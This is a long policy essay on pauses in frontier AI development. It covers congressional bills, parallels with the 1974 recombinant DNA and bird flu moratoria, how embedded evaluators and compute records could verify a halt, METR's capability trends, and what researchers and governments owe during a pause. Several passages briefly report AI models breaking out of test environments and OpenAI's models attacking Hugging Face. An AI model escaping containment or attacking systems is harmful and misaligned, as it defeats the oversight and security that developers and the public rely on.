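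The security incidents then gave lawmakers concrete examples. The FRONTIER Act came out in the same week as the news that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, and in September the sponsors of a bill on controlling AI agents cited that attack. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline, they mentioned expert warnings and models that had broken out of test environments. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention the pauses. The elections probably increased the pressure. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

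The industry's calls for pacing had a more visible influence than its pauses. On 13 September, the day after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in these companies. Its limits on the growth of capabilities go well beyond the audits and reports in the June draft, and are hard to explain without the summer's debate about pacing. Amodei and the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" could have started that debate without stopping any training. The pauses may have made their warnings more believable, but there is little direct evidence that the pauses changed any lawmaker's mind.

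The pauses also gave Congress very little time. The House left Washington on 17 September and did not return until after the November elections, so it was away for all of OpenAI's broadest pause, from 20 September to 1 October. In early December, the campaign group Irreplaceable began calling for a halt to all frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that this would give Congress time to write good legislation. The 18-month delay in the SAFE AI Act suggests how long such a halt might need to last.

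Voluntary restraint can also weaken support for a law, as Malhotra and colleagues found in experiments on environmental programmes. That has not happened among the Democrats leading on AI. On 8 October Schiff said that self-policing was not enough because of "too much profit motive" and a collective-action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Trump, however, prefers self-policing, and if Congress passes a bill in 2027, he could cite the Accord as a reason to veto it.

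## How far the biology precedents apply to AI

No law sets out how AI developers could slow down together, so people have looked to biology for a model. Fountain, a reporter for the radio programme *Planet Money*, presents the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 as a case in which researchers solved the problem AI companies now face. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) draws instead on the Cambridge citizens' board of 1976 and proposes similar assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries. But Cambridge had power over a laboratory within its borders, whereas a town that refused a data centre would not stop a company from training the same model elsewhere.

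Others think the comparison misleads. Rahul Matthan, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, argues in Mint that AI meets none of the five conditions that he thinks made the halt on mirror life possible. The historian José Manuel Sánchez Ron objects in El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* that scientists and a national academy led the 1974 pause, whereas the warnings about AI come from extremely rich businessmen and concern techniques that only their own companies master.

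The biologists also had their own interests to protect, since many accepted strict rules partly to avoid harsher ones from Congress. But they published their methods, so other scientists could judge their warnings. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that OpenAI gave few details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

Katja Grace's 2015 study, *The Asilomar Conference*, is an earlier and more detailed comparison. Grace found that the risks of recombinant DNA were not obviously easier to assess than those of AI, because scientists in the 1970s also relied on intuition and imagined scenarios. However, the feared harms were more familiar, since gloves and quarantine would probably help even against a new germ. Leading figures in the field also worried about recombinant DNA, whereas AI researchers rarely led efforts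 on AI risk in 2015. That has changed, now that the heads of several leading AI companies have called for a slowdown.

### Commercial money and public grants

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max airliner under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. AI is largely a commercial field. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector.

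Commercial motives do not rule out restraint. Stanford applied for a patent during the 1974 pause, and biologists still observed the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some training in 2026. But the NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules by withholding grants, and no public funder has that power over a large AI company. A government would have to create a similar power, for example by requiring a licence that it could revoke.

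People who want AI to slow down disagree about how much competition matters. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who denies that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Irving thinks the danger is great enough that stopping is in each laboratory's own interest, and that each one that stops makes it easier for the next. Samuel Hammond, also quoted there, thinks the companies do feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. He suggests an industry body that would pay for independent checks and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays.

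Events since August fit Hammond's view better. Meta sped up while OpenAI slowed down. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although a Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. But a few months is a short test, and a worse accident would strengthen Irving's argument.

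### How many laboratories would have to stop

The Observer essay describes recombinant DNA as a problem confined to a few laboratories, while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. Matthan likewise calls the AI community large, multinational and divided. That description fits the people who use and study AI, but far fewer can train a frontier model, which takes a huge cluster of specialised chips. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In this respect frontier AI is a better candidate for a pause than embryo editing, which thousands of laboratories could do.

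Having only a few organisations to persuade helps less if one of them refuses. A biologist who broke the 1974 pause might have gained a famous paper, whereas an AI company that kept training could take its rivals' customers. The number of organisations may also grow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes increasing success in spreading one training run across many smaller clusters, which would let more organisations take part in training and make them harder to find.

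### Rivalry between states

No government was counting on being the first to build a mirror bacterium, but the United States and China both have national strategies to lead in AI. Alberto reports that Trump answered Amodei's September proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei himself opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

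There was state rivalry in biology too. The Soviet Union was secretly developing biological weapons during the 1974 pause, and the pause did not stop it. But American biologists were trying to prevent accidents in their own laboratories, and the Soviet programme did not make their precautions less useful. The same reasoning applies to part of the AI problem. A company reduces the risk of losing control of its own model by slowing down, whatever China does. But slowing down unilaterally may increase the risk of losing a military contest.

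Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. Amodei has suggested narrower international agreements. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* lists them as bans on especially dangerous uses, compulsory tests for biological and cyber risks, and possible limits on recursive self-improvement.

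### A general technology and a short list of experiments

The 1974 moratorium covered two types of experiment and let most of biology continue. Matthan argues that a broad AI pause would do far more harm, because AI is now essential to biology, immunology and ecology, the fields that produced the warning about mirror life. He would consider a similar halt only in narrow areas, such as AI that works on its own to help design organisms.

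This argument is stronger against switching AI off than against pausing training. During a training pause, scientists could keep using existing models, as they did during the pauses of 2026. They would lose whatever better models could have done in the meantime, which may be a great deal. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants to slow its development.

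Deciding what to stop is harder in AI than it was in biology. Berg and his colleagues could name antibiotic resistance genes and animal viruses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that the dangers of AI are too poorly understood for anyone to write a rule against dangerous development itself yet, and proposes a rule against large training runs instead. Such a rule would stop some harmless work and miss any danger from a small run. The biologists' list was also a rough guess, and most of what they postponed turned out to be safer than they had feared.

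### What outsiders could verify

Nobody checked whether laboratories observed the pauses of 1974 and 2012, so a verified AI halt would go beyond the biology precedents. Verification may be necessary for AI because companies have more to gain by cheating than the laboratories did. But AI companies are easier to watch in one way, because a large data centre is much harder to hide than a dish of bacteria.

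*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a system based on chemical weapons inspections. Chips would produce secure records of their use, cloud companies would keep logs tied to customers' identities, and inspectors would audit large data centres and make surprise visits to suspicious ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests first excluding chips that could not support a large run, such as those in personal computers, to keep the work manageable.

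These records could show that a company had broken a promise not to start a large run, but they would be much less useful for showing how fast its research was advancing. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's progress had doubled in speed, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. A company could therefore obey a limit on computing power and still speed up.

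Embedded evaluators could see more of this. Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. METR's visit to Anthropic supports his claim. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing and unreleased models, and METR could tell roughly when each model's training had ended. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so Anthropic's partial pause that summer had not stopped its main line of development.

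| What outsiders want to know | Records of computing use | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Has a large training run started? | Yes, if the records cover every large data centre | Yes, in their own company |
| Are researchers using a new model to build the next one? | Probably not | Yes, if they can see usage logs and talk to staff |
| Has progress slowed? | Only if progress depends on computing power | Roughly |
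| Is another company or country training in secret? | Only with inspections or informants | No |

Evaluators also depend on the company's cooperation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, to avoid helping other developers. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than METR would like. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups argued that audits must be compulsory because companies decide how much to disclose voluntarily. Even compulsory audits would need staff, and Hatheway points out that most people able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

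Neither method would find a well-hidden project elsewhere. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore adds other sources of evidence, such as suppliers' documents, cameras in data centres and protected whistleblowers. According to the paper, whistleblowers would probably remain useful even if training moved to many small sites, because many people would have to keep the secret.

A promise must also be precise to be verified. Diario TI notes that Amodei's September plan contained no timetable, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each company should slow down. An evaluator could check whether training had started before January, but not whether Anthropic had "paced" itself enough.

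### How far AI could advance during a pause

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months. They measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend continued for *t* months, that length would grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6).

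| Period | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's broadest pause) | 0.1 | 7% |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's delay) | 0.4 | roughly 30% |
| Seven months (recombinant DNA pause) | 1.9 | nearly 4-fold |
| One year (bird flu pause) | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| 18 months (wait for most of the SAFE AI Act) | 5 | 32-fold |

In November 2026 the best public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours. A 32-fold increase would bring that to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. If Congress wrote detailed rules for the models of 2026, most of those rules would first apply to very different models. This makes the commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model important, because Hashim and colleagues expect it to begin almost immediately.

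The table does not show how much progress each pause prevented. METR's trend follows the best models from any company, so it could continue almost unchanged while Anthropic waited. Anthropic's researchers also kept improving their methods during the delay. To hold back the whole 30%, every leading developer would have to stop both research and training for six weeks. A model that can do tasks 32 times longer is also not necessarily 32 times more dangerous.

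ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error would still put the 18-month increase between about 23-fold and 47-fold. The trend itself may also change, and that would matter more. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, which would give only a sixfold increase in 18 months.

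Real work may also differ from METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. So although the 32-fold figure is a reason for lawmakers to prepare for rapid change, it shouldn't be read as a forecast of what models will do in 2028.

Biologists could follow a slow timetable because nearly all the laboratories involved had stopped. AI developers could do the same in a joint pause. If only one company stops, the problem it is trying to solve may change before it finishes.

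### Lessons for developers

A developer should specify which work will stop. Biologists in 1974 could tell whether an experiment fell under the Berg letter, but in 2016 US officials relied on assumptions to decide whether the funding pause covered coronavirus experiments in Wuhan. For AI, the description should cover pre-training, reinforcement learning and the use of new models in research, because a company that stops only one of these can still advance through the others. The developer should also give a start date, which OpenAI did not do for its two-week pause in August.

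The announcement also needs a condition for restarting. The bird flu researchers at first set only an end date, and their 60-day pause lasted a year. OpenAI did better in September, when it named the security checks that staff had to finish before restarting. Anthropic will extend its current delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Freedom Bunker reports that the company is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Outsiders could judge both promises more easily if Anthropic published the results it needs to see.

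Someone must decide whether the condition has been met, preferably someone who does not lose money while work is stopped. The gene-editing summit of 2015 set conditions but did not say who would decide whether they had been met, and He Jiankui went ahead three years later. Anthropic judged itself under its old policy, and Karnofsky felt pressure to find no reason to pause. The French prion laboratories had to pass an outside audit. An AI company could give its embedded evaluators the auditor's role and publish a list of what they must check.

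Developers should say before a pause what they will use the time for. In 1974, the scientists asked for a conference to assess the hazards, and they held it. The influenza researchers restarted in 2013 without the independent risk assessment that critics wanted, and the dispute returned the following year. In April, months before its summer pause, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments so that staff could catch up on checking them, and the staff found faults in more than 10%. For a longer pause, Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suggests developing better ways to see inside models, giving outside auditors practice, and investigating individual incidents in depth.

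Finally, developers should involve the government before the pause ends. An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement the day after the conference, whereas the bird flu pause ended with three of four planned US measures unfinished. Congress can't write a law in six weeks, but an agency may have time to review safeguards and adopt a standard that officials and developers have already drafted. Anthropic could start that work with the Commerce Department's testing centre before the company's delay ends in January.

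## What researchers owe and what governments owe

No law requires Anthropic to consult the government before its delay ends in January. Whether it should do so anyway is an ethical question of a kind that philosophers have discussed mainly in connection with dual-use research. Seumas Miller, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), uses that term only for deliberate misuse, not for accidents. Responsibility is easier to assign when a virus escapes from a laboratory by accident, because nobody else chose to do harm and most of the responsibility lies with the people running the experiment. It is harder to say what a scientist is responsible for when a terrorist uses a method the scientist published in a journal.

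### Three views of responsibility for misuse

On one view, scientists share responsibility for any misuse they can foresee, because they knowingly supply the means. Miller calls this the "no means to harm" principle: nobody should foreseeably give others the means to do great harm on purpose. His example is mousepox research meant to prevent mouse plagues in Australia by producing a treatment to sterilise mice. The research instead produced a far more virulent virus, and terrorists might be able to alter smallpox in a similar way.

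The principle has exceptions, since most people think it right to give guns to the police. Miller also accepts that scientists are less responsible when somebody else chooses to do the harm. They may not be responsible at all if the harm is unlikely, far in the future and dependent on many other people's decisions.

A second view is that scientists are responsible only for their own intentions and for how careful they are. Some scientists have gone further, saying that they need not think about misuse at all. Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, said that the use of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. The philosopher Thomas Douglas rejects this in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. He points out that most people expect an arms manufacturer to consider what its customers will do with a weapon, even though someone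 else will fire it.

The doctrine of double effect is a more careful way of judging people by their intentions. As *Gain-of-Function Research* explains, it permits an action with a bad effect if four conditions hold:

1. The action is not wrong in itself.
2. The person foresees the bad effect but does not intend it.
3. The action produces the good effect directly, not by means of the bad one.
4. The good effect outweighs the bad one.

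Applying the last condition requires estimating the risk of misuse, so scientists with good intentions still have to consider it. Care also requires thinking to ask whether the work could be misused. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes researchers at an American drug company who used AI to predict which molecules were toxic. They had never considered misuse until a security conference invited them to speak about it. They then set their models to look for more toxicity instead of less, and in under six hours had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX.

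Miller's own account adds a collective duty. Scientists build on one another's results, so he regards research as something they do together and preventing its misuse as a task they share. Each scientist owes a contribution to the institutions that prevent misuse, such as security rules, licensing and training. *Just a Cog in the Machine?* applies a similar idea to nanotechnology, where researchers are too scattered to act as a group, and argues that they may have a duty to organise themselves.

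### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Suppose a virologist knows how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, and is sure that a rival will do the experiment within six months. Many scientists would conclude that they might as well do it first.

If scientists are responsible for foreseeable misuse, the rival's plans reduce the harm that the virologist would cause but do not remove it. As an invented example, suppose that once the method exists, there is a 1% chance each year, until a vaccine is ready, that somebody will use it to kill a million people. If the experiment would not bring the vaccine forward, waiting six months removes about half a percentage point of risk and so saves an expected 5,000 lives, even though the rival then does the same experiment. Douglas adds that small delays may accumulate, because later discoveries depend on earlier ones.

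The answer is less obvious if we judge the virologist by intentions and care. If the rival will do the experiment anyway, the world will get the benefits either way. The virologist therefore cannot dismiss the harm as inevitable and still count the whole benefit as a reason to go ahead, and much of the reason that remains is the credit for being first.

The collective view gives the most practical advice, which is to talk to the rival, the funder and the journals before doing anything. The virologist's certainty may be part of the problem, since if two laboratories are each sure the other will go ahead, both will. In 2012 the bird flu researchers did agree to stop. But if the rival refuses, a duty to organise does not settle whether the virologist should do the experiment. Douglas gives a further reason not to do it, which is that people should avoid joining a group that does wrong together,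 even if their own share makes no difference. He compares this to cutting one's own carbon emissions.

AI companies often make the stronger argument that a rival would do the same work less safely. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there understood the risks but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly (Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*). Amodei puts it more favourably, writing that Anthropic wanted to show that a careful company could succeed commercially, which would lead others to compete on safety.

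A careful company reduces the danger by participating if it replaces a careless one. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, and each new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in a reply and said the company had no plan yet. Anthropic could still be safer than its rivals without a plan, but a company that justifies its participation by saying it is more careful owes outsiders the evidence to check that claim.

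### Dividing the work between researchers and governments

Researchers usually learn of a risk first, and they can stop work the same day. Berg's laboratory gave up its most worrying experiment in 1971, five years before the NIH issued guidelines. Governments are much slower. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

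Governments have powers that researchers lack. They can force a laboratory to stop, punish it if it continues, and compensate people who lose their work or are harmed. They can also represent the people who would suffer in an accident, most of whom will not hear of the experiment beforehand.

A division of labor might therefore be efficient, with scientists concentrating on science and regulators dealing with misuse. Lawyers similarly argue for their own clients and rely on the court to reach a fair verdict. Douglas sees the attraction, because specialists could judge the risks better and scientists would not have to repeat the specialists' work. However, the arrangement fails if regulators do not do their part. He notes that research ethics committees usually examine how scientists do a study, not what others might do with the results.

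Douglas thinks scientists should make at least a brief check when the danger is clear and severe, even if they have good regulators. Such cases are rare, so this would take little time, and it could prevent a disaster. AI developers in the United States have a heavier duty, because Congress has not yet passed a law that would let somebody else judge whether they should continue.

### Should scientists govern themselves?

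The classic argument for self-regulation comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He thought that scientists coordinate best when each is free to choose problems based on everyone else's results, and that orders from above would destroy this cooperation. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, describe two further arguments, that outside control may delay life-saving discoveries and that even the threat of censorship may discourage scientists from useful work.

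Evans and colleagues reply that scientists are poorly placed to judge security risks, partly because some of the relevant information is secret. Scientists also need publications to advance their careers. In 2005, the NSABB unanimously supported publishing a paper on how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, said he would have published it even if the board had voted against it. Miller is also sceptical of self-regulation, because thousands of scientists have worked on weapons of mass destruction.

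Some academics still regard safety as somebody else's job. In interviews reported in *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia*, many interviewees thought safety concerns should not constrain research too much. Several seemed to fear that accepting responsibility for later uses would make them legally liable. A regulator could reduce that fear by specifying what researchers must check and when they have done enough.

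But governments have their own interests. Miller warns that states competing for wealth and military power may not regulate their laboratories for the good of humanity. Evans and colleagues add that repressive governments routinely defend censorship by calling what they suppress dangerous. Evans and colleagues would let governments restrict the most dangerous findings, but would not let an agency do so on its own estimate of costs and benefits without outside oversight. This compromise is sensible because it does not require anyone to trust either scientists or officials completely.

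As Capron told the scientists at Asilomar, being an expert on a risk does not give anyone the right to decide how much of it other people should bear. An elected government has a better claim to decide that, at least for its own citizens. But a pandemic or an escaped AI model could also harm people in other countries, who had no vote, so even a democratic government should not make the decision alone.

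### Who should set the pace of AI?

The same dispute broke out over AI after Amodei's first essay on pacing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that the heads of AI companies should not design their own supervision. He says that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine banks that break the rules. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as Anthropic's staff, the money would probably come from people who had invested heavily in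 the company.

METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, says it takes no money from AI companies. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has exposed faults in OpenAI's monitoring. A government could remove much of the doubt about evaluators' independence by choosing and paying them itself.

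Critics on the right accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the officials who regulate it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in forty years, and argues that compulsory audits would favour large companies. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Rules limited to frontier models would spare most small companies, but not those trying to catch up with the leaders.

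Townhall also complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability for harm, which would cost Anthropic more. Amodei has since responded that companies should still face lawsuits even if they obey a safety law.

Critics on the left worry more that the rules will be too weak. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) recalled that technology companies began to support regulation of facial recognition in 2019, when many people wanted to ban police use of it. With Microsoft's support, Washington state then passed a law that provided for optional audits instead of a ban. Brennan, Kak and Myers West feared that AI companies would similarly obtain a weak federal law that overrode stronger state ones. Their concern was reasonable, since Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would have overridden some state rules.

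White House adviser David Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government to slow down. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to "go ahead" and do it if their models were so frightening, and said they had good business reasons to, since a serious cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits. Sacks is right that a company can stop alone, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since halted some training, but his answer does not address companies that continue.

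Amodei also prefers regulation because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is overstated. Amodei also wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account of the November essay, says he now wants the government to be able to block a model's training as well as its release. That power would apply to Anthropic too, which is evidence that his position isn't purely self-interested.

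### The timing of Anthropic's share sale

Amodei called for a slowdown just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because the safety concerns would make it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* calls this a dig at a rival, since OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready. Anthropic went ahead, and by 1 December Hot Air put its value at about $1.5 trillion.

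The timing is weak evidence about Amodei's motives. Warning about AI's dangers could have lowered the share price, and the securities lawyer John Coffee told Hindustan Times that a sharp fall in AI shares might make Anthropic reconsider the sale. But he also said that a company that properly discloses its risks is less exposed to fraud claims if disaster strikes. Warning the public was therefore compatible with selling shares, whatever Amodei believed.

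The sale may matter more for Anthropic's future decisions, because its managers now answer to public shareholders as well. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) argues that this could improve safety. It suggests a law for safety controls modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes managers assess their financial controls and, at many companies, has outside auditors check them. This would help with dangers that could cost the company money. Shareholders have less reason to object to dangers that would harm other people at no cost to the company.

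The Tribune argues that companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts, and this holds even if Amodei's motives are perfect. The companies' self-interest is a good reason for others to examine their proposals, but it does not make the proposals wrong.

### Signing, refusing, reporting and resigning

Individual researchers have duties too, even when their employers or governments do nothing. Signing a statement is the easiest step, but it commits them to little unless the statement specifies what the signatories will do. Unlike the influenza researchers' letter of 2012, "Pacing the Frontier" did not specify this.

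Researchers give up more when they refuse to do dangerous work. In 2005 a group of the world's science academies issued principles, later endorsed in more than 60 countries, saying that scientists should refuse research that has only harmful consequences (*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*). That rule is too narrow to help much, since almost any experiment has some possible benefit. The academies also set a more demanding standard, that a good conscience does not justify ignoring possible misuse. A researcher can often refuse one step and continue the rest, as Janet Mertz did when she made virus hybrids but did not put them into bacteria.

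Reporting a danger matters most when someone else is about to cause it. The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans had no obvious official to tell, which reduces their blame, but they could still have warned his university or the Chinese authorities. Unlike a private objection, a report gives people with more power a chance to stop the plan.

Coxon, 27, resigned after three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" (Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*). He did not think any company could safely build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a joint slowdown, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

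The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argued that Coxon should say which decisions had endangered people and give the evidence. That is a fair request, because regulators cannot act on a general alarm. But Coxon's main complaint was that the companies were racing to build something they did not know how to control, and Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had no plan yet.

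Townhall reports that Coxon's post drew 165 million views and that Senator Sanders introduced a bill for a new AI agency within days. This suggests that Coxon could reach far more people by leaving publicly than by leaving quietly, though it does not prove that the resignation caused the bill. But when a researcher who worries about safety leaves, the company may hire one who does not. Researchers may therefore do more good by staying if they can still refuse dangerous work or report it to somebody able to act, but they should leave if they can do neither.

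### What each owes while a pause lasts

Researchers who join a pause owe it to the others to comply, because each has given up work on the understanding that the rest will too. If they suspect a rival of cheating, they should say so before restarting. They should also say what they have stopped and what they have not. Anthropic did not disclose its summer halt until the end of August, so other companies and lawmakers could not take it into account before then.

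Researchers also owe it to the government to share what they know about the danger, including evidence that it is smaller than they thought, because officials rarely have the expertise or access to find such evidence themselves. Roy Curtiss gave the NIH evidence of this kind in 1977.

A government should start work on rules as soon as a pause begins, because the delay sets researchers back. It should decide which body can end the pause and keep that body running, as the US government failed to do with its ethics board for in vitro fertilisation. It should also require everyone else who could do the dangerous work to stop, so that careful laboratories do not fall behind careless ones.

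A pause may protect millions of people, but the burden falls on a few. Governments could share that burden by extending the grants of students and junior researchers whose projects have stopped, and by paying for safety studies during the pause. Rich AI companies have a much weaker claim to compensation, but their employees need a government office that will take reports of danger and stop companies from firing the people who make them.

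Governments also have a duty to people who would benefit from the research. *Anticipation in the biosciences and the human right to science* describes a right to scientific progress alongside a right to expect scientists to act responsibly, so officials should release harmless projects as soon as they can identify them. Tuberculosis patients, for example, had an interest in a quick review of the projects that the NIH suspended in 2025.
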